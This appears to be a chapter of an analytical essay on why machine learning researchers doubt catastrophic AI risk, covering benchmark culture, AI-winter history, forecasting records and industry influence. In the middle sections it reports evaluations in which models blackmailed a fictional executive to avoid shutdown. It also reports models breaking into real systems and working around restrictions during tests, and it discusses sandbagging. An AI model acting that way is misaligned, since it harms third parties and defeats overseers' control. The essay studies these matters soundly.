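A machine learning researcher who hears that some future system might escape human control has no model to test, because nobody has built the system. Nobody can draw a random sample of worlds that contain it either, and a single failure might end the testing. The claim therefore has no score. It also describes an astonishing machine and attracts attention and money, so it looks like the kind of claim that the common task framework was designed to keep out. John Pierce criticized similar glamour in speech recognition research.

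A researcher who sets a claim aside because he cannot measure it has done nothing unreasonable, since scientists cannot work on everything. When Ng compared the problem with overpopulation on Mars, he explained that he did not know how to work on it productively. But it is easy to go from "I can't measure this" to "this is unlikely", which is an opinion about the risk that the demand for scores does not support. Someone who strictly insists on measurement should call the probability unknown. Ng's estimate of one in 10 million over a century has no more test data behind it than an estimate of 10 percent.

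It is unclear how many researchers dismiss a risk because it hasn't been measured. Most respondents to the AI Impacts survey put the risk of catastrophe well above zero, although they had no measurements of one to go on. The habit of relying on benchmarks evidently doesn't stop researchers from estimating a risk when asked.

Field cites Steinhardt's contrast between an Engineering and a Philosophy approach, which describes the same divide from inside machine learning. Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* (January 2022) uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer as an example of a thought experiment that the Philosophy side is willing to consider. It is an imagined machine that turns everything within reach into paperclips because making them is its only goal. Both sides agree that badly chosen objectives are an important problem that will probably get worse, though engineers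 base this on cases like Facebook's recommender system and philosophers on conceptual arguments. Only the Philosophy side thinks the problem could threaten humanity's existence.

Steinhardt estimated the median machine learning researcher's sympathy for the Philosophy approach at about 0 percent. This was one person's impression, and it was either too low or is now out of date, since half of Field's respondents expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

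Steinhardt himself began mostly on the Engineering side, and empirical evidence was part of what changed his mind. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, he argues that increases in scale have repeatedly changed AI systems' abilities in kind as well as in degree. His examples include machine learning itself, which people had discussed since the 1950s but became dominant only in the 1980s and 1990s. The model that won Wayne's contest was also of a type that dated from the 1960s but had lacked the computing power and data to work well. If new abilities tend to appear with scale, an engineer has an empirical reason to distrust predictions that simply extrapolate from today's systems, and some reason to consider thought experiments. Steinhardt also thinks that the philosophers underrate data, and that findings about current systems carry over surprisingly far to later ones.

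### Complaints from inside the field

Koch and Peterson use "epistemic monoculture" in the title of their history narrowly, to mean the field's commitment to building ever-larger deep learning models. They estimated how often papers at 14 leading AI venues used each of five approaches between 1993 and 2018. Work on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, after a neural network had won the ImageNet contest for recognizing objects in photographs, while work on the other approaches stayed flat. They argue that when a top benchmark score decides whether a paper matters, the safest way to get one is to make a small change to the current best method. They add that large companies had the data and computers to make models bigger, and little reason to explore anything riskier.

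This gives a mechanism for the narrowing of topics that Lu and colleagues measured with keywords, but the harms Koch and Peterson trace to it are energy use, loss of privacy and bias. They did not study opinions about catastrophe. People who agree on a method can still disagree about where it leads. Some of the people most convinced that larger models will keep improving are also the most alarmed, and in the London survey, researchers who thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable were more likely than others to worry about extinction.

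At a leading machine learning conference in 2017, Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because its practitioners could not explain why it worked. LeCun replied angrily that rejecting methods that work better, only because theory can't yet explain them, is like looking for lost car keys under a streetlight when you know you dropped them somewhere else. The analogy also fits researchers who study only the dangers they can measure with benchmarks.

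In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) object to what researchers infer from scores. Wayne's contests had a narrow practical purpose, such as transcribing speech. Later benchmarks claim to measure something as broad as "language understanding" with whatever tasks their makers had at hand. Raji and colleagues think this turns the common task framework into a way of promoting the "glamour and deceit" it was supposed to prevent. Bender and her co-author Hanna later dismissed the extinction warnings in Scientific American. Their skepticism can't come from trusting benchmarks too much, because they reject the scores that companies present as progress toward general intelligence. People who reject those scores have one less reason to expect dangerous machines.

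Reliance on benchmarks can raise or lower concern about catastrophic AI risk. Church and Kordoni (2022), in *Emerging Trends*, warn that chasing top scores could lead to claims of superhuman performance and unrealistic expectations. A researcher who sees every score rise may become more worried about the future than one who distrusts the tests.

Researchers still rely on benchmarks despite complaints about them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 100 critical publications from the previous decade, more than half of them from 2023 or later. Two of the problems it describes matter especially for judging whether a model is dangerous. Developers can deliberately make a model underperform on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Scores on safety benchmarks also correlate strongly with general ability, so a company can present a more capable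 model as a safer one.

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) complains of "benchmark myopia" in *Position*, a paper for one of the field's main conferences. He argues that researchers who chase a single score cannot tell which of their changes raised it or why. He proposes that they start with a hypothesis about how a system works, derive a "signature" (a pattern of behavior that should appear if the hypothesis is right) and design an experiment to look for it. Diaz-Rodriguez does not discuss catastrophic risk, but his method would let a strict empiricist examine arguments about it. Instrumental convergence is one such hypothesis, and a signature of it would be a model that acts to prevent its own replacement.

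### The case for demanding scores

The demand for benchmark scores has a good record. It exposed empty promises about speech recognition and overturned the field's own prejudices. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma until striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood started to change minds, and he admires the community's willingness to change them. In the same collection, Max Welling says solid benchmarking will be the key to progress and to "keeping us honest". If researchers doubt catastrophe because they demand scores, and this demand usually exposes false claims, their shared doubt deserves some trust.

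Moritz Hardt makes the fullest defense of benchmarks in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He grants the critics nearly everything, and adds that researchers broke the statistical rules by putting hidden test sets on the internet for anyone to reuse. But models that rank high on ImageNet also rank high on other data sets. Researchers built a data set called ImageNot, similar to ImageNet in size but as different as possible otherwise, and the main ImageNet-era designs ranked in the same order when trained on it. Only the rankings carried over from one data set to another, not the scores.

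Benchmarks are better for choosing between models than for judging danger. A reliable ranking shows which models perform better, but not whether a model would resist its operators. Hardt reports that rankings have become less stable with language models. Adding weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark, for example, can change the order of the leaders. Researchers are also running out of ways to test models as the models become more capable than the people evaluating them.

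Pierce's case shows that someone with high standards of evidence can be right about existing systems and wrong about later ones. He was right that speech researchers of the 1960s were promising too much. But he held that a general speech-to-text machine was impossible unless it knew a language about as well as a native speaker, which implied that engineers should wait for better science. Liberman reports that by 2010, decades of small improvements had made speech recognition quite workable in many applications without any major breakthrough.

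Whether the researchers' rule tracks the truth depends on whether tests would reveal a real danger in time. Suppose that researchers who follow the rule stay unworried until a test shows them a danger. Let d be the probability that tests would have shown it by now if it is real, and f the probability that tests would have raised a false alarm by now if it is not. The researchers' continued calm then favors a small risk by this ratio:

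(1 − f) / (1 − d)

In 2012, no system was capable enough to reveal much about advanced AI, so d and f were both close to 0 and the ratio was close to 1. The calm of that period was therefore almost no evidence either way. If d has since risen to 0.5 and f to 0.05, calm favors a small risk by 1.9 to 1. If d were 0.9, the ratio would be 9.5 to 1. These values are only illustrations. The number of researchers does not appear in the formula because they are all waiting for the same tests.

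### What the tests of 2025 and 2026 measured

Evaluators have now looked for signs of instrumental convergence. In 2025 Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company. In one run the model read internal emails suggesting that it would be shut down, and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. According to The Jerusalem Post, the tests produced blackmail or other misconduct in as many as 96 percent of scenarios, most often when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

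A researcher trained on benchmarks can fairly object that this breaks the second of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions. Anthropic wrote the scenarios, so the 96 percent applies to scenarios like those and cannot be used to estimate how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. The test also resembles the toy-problem demonstrations that impressed people before Wayne's contests. Anthropic has since published case studies in which AI agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript. It calls them "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models", which is close to what the Engineering side had asked for. It also reports substantial progress in reducing misbehavior on the original blackmail tests, although a developer's success on a test it already knows is weak evidence about new situations.

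In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that several of its models, including Claude Mythos 5, had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. To find out whether the models had believed they were in a simulation, Anthropic edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that they were not. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm. Anthropic also said that the models had never strayed from their assigned exercises, had sometimes tried to stop, and had not concealed what they did.

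On October 9, Anthropic reported more unintended actions during evaluations and internal use, this time on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Unlike the blackmail tests, these incidents happened in the real world, but they are not a random sample, so they do not yield a rate that would apply to other uses.

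Others have tried to estimate the overall risk. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the company's deployed models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, noted in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic also applied this conclusion to future models, within a stated scope. Anthropic was thus reasoning from tests of existing systems to systems that did not yet exist, which skeptics say cannot be done. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

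Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered three kinds of catastrophic risk and gave the most formal treatment to misalignment in high-stakes settings, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026). METR reviewed the misalignment part in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

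METR's finding supports skepticism about catastrophic risk from today's models. It is much less reassuring about later models because it rests on limited ability, which developers are working to increase. It is also hard to get strong assurance from good behavior in tests. If a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the most anyone can conclude with 95 percent confidence is that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and the trials must resemble real use closely enough that the model behaves the same way in both.

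### Whether the measurements moved anyone

If researchers are skeptical because they want measurements, they should become less skeptical as measurements of misbehavior arrive. Small or ambiguous results justify only a small change, but researchers should still take them into account.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* assesses the experiments on deception and reaches no conclusion about loss of control. A standard of evidence should work this way, leaving the question open instead of treating loss of control as unlikely.

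LeCun also had an explanation for the 2026 incidents, telling Forlini that badly designed sandboxes were to blame. He was right that an open internet connection let Anthropic's models out. But a sandbox only determines what a model can reach, so its design doesn't explain why the model kept attacking after the researchers had made it clearer that the target was real. LeCun also gave his explanation after the events, whereas Jelinek's method depended on fixing the criteria in advance. Following that method would mean that, before anyone runs a test, skeptics name the result that would change their minds and safety specialists name the result that would reassure them.

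Ng still called the extinction warnings mostly science fiction in September 2026, after the first incidents had become public. Two famous skeptics are only part of the profession, though, and the large surveys of researchers' views on risk predate the misbehavior results. The two have responded little to these results compared with how quickly the field took up deep learning after 2012. The comparison is a little unfair, because the misbehavior results are not decisive in the way the ImageNet result was on the question it addressed. Researchers who switched to neural networks could also publish better benchmark scores almost at once, but revising an estimate of catastrophe doesn't improve a benchmark score.

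### Overlap with the memory of hype

Today's machine learning researchers learned to ask for benchmark scores from people who had picked up the habit because of earlier hype and broken promises. According to Liberman, DARPA's first motive for the common task method was to persuade skeptics that its new speech program would avoid glamour and deceit. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, trace the method to the AI winter that followed an earlier boom, and doubt that any other sort of program could have won funding in America at the time.

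How far to discount the skeptics' agreement depends on whether reliance on benchmarks and the memory of hype are separate influences. Suppose each accounts for a tenth of the variance in researchers' errors. If the influences are unrelated, the error correlation is 0.2, and even a very large group provides no more evidence than five independent judgments. If they are one influence under two names, the correlation is 0.1 and the limit is ten judgments. In that case, adding up separate estimates for the two would make the skeptics' agreement look like weaker evidence than it is.

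Respect for benchmarks and memory of past hype can lead researchers to different conclusions about the recent measurements of misbehavior, most of which come from the companies that sell the models. A researcher who cares only about scores should take these results seriously after checking the method, while one who mainly remembers hype may suspect that a company reporting its product's alarming abilities is advertising, much as Ng believes that the industry stokes fear for publicity. Results from outside evaluators such as METR would better show which influence is at work, because someone who dismissed those as advertising too would no longer be judging by scores.

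## Memories of failed AI predictions

Researchers who regard a company's alarming test results as advertising have some historical grounds for doing so. The founders of AI made promises they did not keep, governments and businesses lost money on later promises, and older researchers still tell newcomers about these failures. This history gives thousands of people the same reason to doubt new bold claims about AI, whether that it will cure every disease or that it will kill everyone.

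### The founders' forecasts

Muehlhauser (2016) studied old AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was investigating the risks of advanced AI, and read many of them in their original context. By his account, AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. Three well-known predictions from those years included a date or a rough timeframe.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
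| Herbert Simon, 1957 | A computer will be the world's chess champion | 1967 | A computer beat the reigning champion in 1997 |
| I. J. Good, 1962 | Machines will design better machines and set off explosive progress in science | 1978 | No explosion came, and by 1970 Good expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967 | People will have "substantially solved" the problem of creating AI | Within a generation | AI spent the 1990s in a slump |

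Herbert Simon's chess prediction came true 30 years late. I. J. Good's prediction is the closest to today's warnings, because it involved machines that improve themselves, which many safety specialists fear. No such machine had been built by the date he gave.

People who retell this history sometimes exaggerate how wrong the predictions were. They often quote Simon's 1960 forecast that within 20 years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do, but in the same passage he wrote that people would keep an advantage in many jobs, including some manual work and some kinds of problem solving. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article has other plain errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Another of Simon's 1960 forecasts is harder to excuse.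 *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a computing history column in Communications of the ACM, reports that he expected machines to be able to replace people in every function of an organization in "much less than 25 years".

Most early AI publications gave no forecast. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent correctly expected them to take more than 50.

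Some people doubted these predictions at the time. At a 1961 panel, Minsky said he could not rule out that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory. (Muehlhauser notes that a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times faster.) John Pierce, who later attacked speech recognition, answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

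### The Lighthill report and a disputed winter

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the field by James Lighthill, a mathematician famous for his work on fluids. According to Communications of the ACM, the council commissioned it to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important center for AI. Lighthill wrote that the report would describe how the field appears to a lay person after two months of reading and discussion.

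Lighthill (1973) found respectable achievements in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain. He thought the work meant to join them into one science, mostly building robots and general problem solvers, had failed. He mainly blamed the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows so fast with the size of the problem that extra computing power hardly helps. He reported that most people in the field admitted disappointment, yet able scientists were still writing to him that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He replied that "one may be wise to compare the predictions of the past against performance".

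Lighthill's pessimism about general-purpose programs held up for the rest of the century, but he also thought reading handwriting was "completely out of reach" for machines, which now do it almost perfectly.

Many histories say his report brought on a first AI winter, a period when funding and interest collapsed after failed promises. An article in Communications of the ACM disputes this with membership figures. The main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the worst years. Cuts in American military funding did hurt a few elite laboratories, but their researchers and graduates were the people most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs, so their experience came to be remembered as the whole field's. Membership measures interest, not funding, so those researchers may have remembered their own experience accurately,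 but the profession's memory of the 1970s still seems to come from a few laboratories.

### Expert systems and the winter that did happen

In the early 1980s companies began buying expert systems, programs that applied rules engineers had drawn from interviews with human specialists. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes XCON, which worked out how to assemble customers' orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Its first version had 480 rules, and the company said XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Japan announced a ten-year national program in 1981, and the United States, Britain and other European countries responded with their own.

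By 1984, researchers who remembered the 1960s had grown nervous. At that year's meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale described "deep unease" among people who had been in the field for more than about four years. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion. McDermott asked the audience to imagine that within five years the military's self-driving vehicles would fail, every startup would collapse, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people called this the "AI Winter", but he thought it unlikely. His fellow panelist Roger Schank recalled a colleague warning him ten years earlier that he was promising too much. Schank had answered that he thought he could do it all in ten years, but he admitted on the panel that he might not manage it in fifty.

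Most of McDermott's scenario came true. The Defense Department's research agency dropped its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, though its speech recognition work, which used shared tests, went well. Companies that had bought expert systems to replace scarce specialists found that they needed new specialists to maintain the systems. By 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff doing this, which few other firms could afford. No AI researcher won the Turing Award from 1995 to 2010. People who worked on neural networks continued under other names, including machine learning, because "AI" had come to mean programs that manipulate symbols by rules of logic.

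The profession remembers this collapse best, but the collapse is hardly a test of forecasts of general AI, because almost nobody was making them. Muehlhauser found only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. Investors in the 1980s had bet on narrow products, which disappointed them.

### What studies of the old forecasts found

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known attempt to assess past AI predictions. It drew on a database of 257 predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. About a third of the forecasts it classed as expert put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, soon enough to make the forecaster's work seem important but far enough off to avoid embarrassment if the forecast was wrong. The paper also tested the joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death.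 It found no support for this, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

Armstrong and Sotala gave a good reason why experts would predict AI badly. People learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, but someone who predicts human-level AI waits decades for an answer. The same is true of skeptics who predict that it won't come.

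Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' forecasts looked like amateurs', was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traced it in 2016 to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether the forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed, and Armstrong reclassified the forecasts. AI researchers placed strong AI 10 to 25 years away in 27 percent of their predictions and more than 75 years away in 23 percent. For people who worked specifically on general intelligence, the figures were 54 and 8 percent. Mainstream researchers were therefore already more cautious than the enthusiasts whose failed predictions they are now supposed to have learned from.

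Muehlhauser adds that the collected forecasts come from a narrow group of people. Of 65 individual predictions, 46 came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, or people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A later Open Philanthropy study of long-range forecasts in general found that most were too vague to score and seldom said how confident the forecaster was. The claim that AI forecasts usually fail therefore rests more on a few famous cases than on a systematic count of predictions.

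### From broken promises to doubted dangers

Failed promises about AI are relevant to warnings about its dangers because both usually assume that machines will become far more capable. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the connection in 1963, when he considered what people would do if machines became smarter than they are and started to take over. Judging by the machines of the day and how hard they were to program, he wrote that "this bridge is a long way in the future", which remained true for decades.

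A week after the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI, Ng (2023) recalled in *Existential Risk?* that Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had warned of existential risk when deep learning took off about ten years earlier. "The current wave of fears about AI feels similar to me," he wrote, though he granted that this one was stronger and that prominent scientists shared it. He also pointed to a website that collects old panics, such as the fear that elevators cause brain fever, and promised to keep an open mind.

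Ng was comparing warnings with other warnings, which are harder to judge in hindsight than promises. Simon's chess forecast could be judged wrong in 1967 because it had a deadline. Ten years without disaster do not disprove a warning about machines more capable than any yet built, unless the person who gave it predicted disaster within that time. A collection of needless fears also leaves out the justified ones, such as doctors' fears about leaded gasoline in the 1920s.

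Suppose, though, that the failed promises are the right comparison. Armstrong and Sotala found 15 predictions of human-level AI whose dates had already passed. A rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds after *n* failures in a row, for someone who began with no idea of the success rate:

1 / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next forecast succeeds after 15 failures is 1 in 17, or about 6 percent. If the 15 forecasters shared so many assumptions that their failures amount to only three independent trials, the chance is 1 in 5. Counting every failure as independent exaggerates the evidence, just as counting every skeptic as independent does. Neither figure is a serious forecast, but the rule shows how little a run of failures can prove. It would take about ten million failures to reach Ng's one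 in 10 million by this rule alone. A catastrophe is less likely than the machines that might cause it, since something must also go wrong, but old chess predictions can't be used to estimate how much less likely. The record would also consist entirely of failures if the first success were near.

The same inference has misled the field before. Elaine Rich's widely used 1983 textbook spent only two sentences on learning programs that start from a random network, because none had "met with any degree of success". Today's neural networks start that way, and most of the AI that people now use depends on them. Still, a student who ignored such programs because of the book would have missed little for two decades.

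This history is still evidence. An outsider who learns for the first time what happened to XCON should become warier of promises about AI that come with dates, but only once. A second researcher who brings up the AI winter is describing the same events, and she would bring them up whether or not the present warnings were sound, so her doubt adds no more evidence than the belief of one of Goldman's disciples.

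In the early 1970s Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU held an impressive conversation about colored blocks on a table, and even Lighthill praised it. Winograd later said that he had scripted the dialogue carefully and that the program had never worked reliably, even in its small world of blocks. People who have watched demonstrations like this fail may be better than outsiders at recognizing others that will. That skill helps them judge whether a system can do what its makers claim, but it helps less in judging what would happen if the system could.

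### Veterans and newcomers

If living through an AI winter made people skeptical, veterans should doubt catastrophe more than newcomers do. There is little direct evidence that they do. McDermott's remark about who felt uneasy in 1984 supports the idea, but those people were uneasy about overselling. Three of the best-known veterans, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and LeCun, worked on neural networks when the field was out of fashion and shared the 2018 Turing Award. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement on extinction, while LeCun is not worried. All three went through the same winter, so it cannot explain why they disagree.

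Newcomers to AI look more worried in one survey, which AI Digest ran and the research group Epoch AI analyzed. It collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people. Nearly three-quarters of them had some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80 percent of those had five years or less. Three-quarters of all respondents gave more than a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. But respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and social media posts, so they already followed forecasts of fast progress. The survey therefore doesn't show whether they worried because they were new to the field or because they were already interested in such forecasts.

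Comparing countries offers another rough test. The AI winter mainly affected the United States and Britain, while in South Korea AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia gave higher probabilities of disaster than others did. This would be expected if memories of the winter made researchers more skeptical, though those who studied in Asia differ from their colleagues in many other ways.

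Most of today's researchers entered the field after 2010 and know the AI winters only from others' accounts. Jang (2019), in *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI Panel Discussion"*, posted passages from the 1984 discussion because they described "the feelings of many an AI researcher today". The association that hosted McDermott's panel has since held another, on "AI perception versus reality" (AIhub, *AAAI presidential panel*, 2026). Since these researchers add no experience of their own, this inherited memory is about as close to a pure common cause of skepticism as a profession can have.

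### Forecasts since 2020

The lesson of the AI winters is to expect less than enthusiasts promise, and until about 2021 that rule still worked tolerably well. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that a July 2021 analysis of 64 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected AI to progress faster than it did.

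Then experts began to underestimate progress in language models. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports that in mid-2022 a large majority of computational linguists rejected the idea that scaling up current methods could solve practically any important problem in their field. They also thought the idea was much more popular among their colleagues than it was, so people wary of hype overestimated how much of it there was. ChatGPT came out a few months later, and the blog Planned Obsolescence concluded that the language models of 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Robots, however, progressed more slowly. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares forecasts with what happened. AI could write simple sorting programs in 2021, five years ahead of the forecast, but it could not yet fold laundry as well as the best humans, as had been forecast for that year.

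Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were experts on these threats and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they had assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
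|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

No AI system had reached gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad when Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* previewed the July 2025 contest, but AI systems did so that month. The forecasters who underestimated AI progress were not simply cautious about technology, since they expected far more carbon capture and much cheaper green hydrogen than actually came about. The superforecasters, who qualified through their forecasting rather than their knowledge of AI, underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did. This counts against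 blaming machine learning's professional culture for the underestimates.

The worried newcomers in the 2025 survey did better. According to Epoch AI, their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, was 40 percent, and the best model scored 40.7. They overshot on only one of five benchmarks, a test of software repairs where they expected 88 percent and the result was 81. On a cybersecurity test they expected 62 percent and the result was 82. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, and the total was about $30 billion. On the whole they guessed slightly low, although a veteran of the AI winters would expect people this worried about AI to exaggerate.

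### Underestimating ability and underestimating danger

These surprises remove much of the reason for thinking the danger too distant to matter because AI would advance slowly. They do less damage to the views that the risk is negligible or overstated, which often rest on other grounds. Some skeptics believe that AI systems will remain tools without goals, or that people can always switch them off, and an AI's Olympiad medal has no bearing on either belief. The journalist Matthews makes a similar distinction in *The AI people have been right a lot*. He once thought that people who staked their careers on AI's importance were making a bad bet, and he now says he bungled it, but he does not count his failure to adopt their exact assessment of the dangers as part of his error.

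The tournament compared participants' accuracy on short-run questions with their estimates of long-term risk and found almost no correlation. Short-run accuracy therefore gives little reason to trust the worried participants over the unworried, or the reverse.

The absence of a catastrophe so far does little to show whether skeptics or those who worry about catastrophic risk are right. Suppose that in 2023 one researcher put the risk at 5 percent, spread evenly over the years to 2100, while a skeptic put it near zero. Three years without a catastrophe favor the skeptic by a likelihood ratio of about 1.002 to 1.

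OpenAI rates its models by how much they could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Forecasters in the 2025 survey estimated the chance that this rating would rise from "medium" to "high" during the year. Their median estimate was 30 percent, and the rating rose. Many had argued that models would not give real help to people without expert training. Although most of the forecasters feared catastrophe, they had underestimated one of the more direct ways to cause one.

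## Employers, careers and what researchers say in public

Courses, benchmarks and stories about the AI winter influence researchers wherever they work, but an employer's interests mainly influence the people it pays or might hire, so their effect is easier to test. If money produces skepticism, people who earn their living from AI products should doubt the danger more than their colleagues at universities. Recent evidence from the companies that build the most capable models suggests the opposite. Critics say this is because these companies profit from fear of AI.

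### Three routes from money to opinion

Money can change what a researcher believes. Someone whose salary and stock depend on a product may look harder for flaws in the argument that it is dangerous than in the argument that it is safe, and end up sincerely reassured.

Money can also change who stays without changing anyone's beliefs. If a company employs 1,000 researchers, 400 of whom fear a catastrophe, and half of those 400 quit, the share of worried staff drops from 40 to 25 percent. If the 200 who quit move to universities, the profession is as worried as before. If they leave AI, or if people like them never enter it, the profession looks less worried than the full group of people who considered the question.

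Finally, worried people may stay and keep quiet. Suppose one in ten of the 600 unworried researchers discusses the subject in public, but only one in 50 of the 400 worried ones does. The public then hears from 60 unworried researchers and eight worried ones, so about 12 percent of the researchers it hears from are worried, compared with 40 percent at the company.

| What money does | Current staff in a survey without names | Current staff in public | People who have left |
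|---|---|---|---|
| Changes beliefs | Less worried | Less worried | May grow more worried once the pay stops |
| Drives worried people away | Less worried | Less worried | More worried than those who stayed |
| Keeps worried people quiet | No change | Less worried | Speak more freely than before |

Each route calls for a different correction. Changed beliefs are a common cause of the kind that the effective number measures. If worried people leave, the opinions of those who remain can be independent and still mislead, because some of the evidence is missing, and the correction is to find the people who left. Silence distorts public debate but should hardly affect a survey that publishes no names, such as the one by AI Impacts, so researchers' fear of their employers is unlikely to explain that survey's 5 percent median.

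### How much of the field companies pay for

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, described how companies came to dominate the field. In 2004 about 21 percent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry, and by 2020 almost 70 percent did. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021. Companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI that year, a total that surely covers much besides research, while US government agencies outside defense allocated $1.5 billion.

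The latest figures come from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. It uses a list of notable models that Epoch AI picks by hand, for reasons such as record performance or heavy citation. Companies produced 87 of the 95 models from 2025, companies and universities together produced five, and a university working alone produced one. Companies' models also used the most computing power, which is a rough guide to where the money is concentrated.

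Universities produced 68 percent of the 2024 AI publications whose authors' institutions are known, and industry produced 11.5 percent, although industry's share was about a quarter in the United States. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and six in 2024. Most surveys of AI researchers find their respondents through publications, so they mainly measure opinion at universities. They reach few of the people who build frontier models, whose pay gives them the largest stake in the debate over catastrophic risk.

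Companies also hire most new AI PhDs, though a smaller share than before. According to *AI in Academia*, a summary of the Stanford report's education findings, 62.75 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry in 2024, down from a peak of 77 percent in 2022. Stanford HAI writes that industry's share stayed flat, which can't be right if these figures are correct. The number of PhDs going to industry stayed about the same, because the total number of new PhDs rose by 22 percent over the two years.

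How far company pay could reduce the value of researchers' agreement depends on how many of them it influences. Suppose it accounts for a fifth of the variance in the errors of those it influences and for none in anyone else's. Two people's errors share this cause only if both are under its influence. If a fraction *q* of researchers are, the average correlation across all pairs is therefore:

ρ = 0.2 × q²

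If *q* is 11.5 percent, industry's share of the papers, ρ is about 0.003, and a very large group of researchers counts as up to about 380 independent judgments. With the American figure of a quarter, the limit is 80. If *q* is 63 percent, assuming that doctoral students already think like employees of the companies most of them will join, the limit falls to about 13. Money could therefore strongly influence the people it reaches and still have little effect on the profession as a whole, unless it also influences people the companies don't yet employ.

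### Whether industry staff doubt more

Surveys give little evidence that industry researchers are more skeptical than academics. The London team found worry about existential risk equally common in industry and academia, and the two groups' average ratings were close in Field's 2025 survey. But "industry" in these surveys includes everyone from bank analysts to the staff of frontier labs, whose interests differ.

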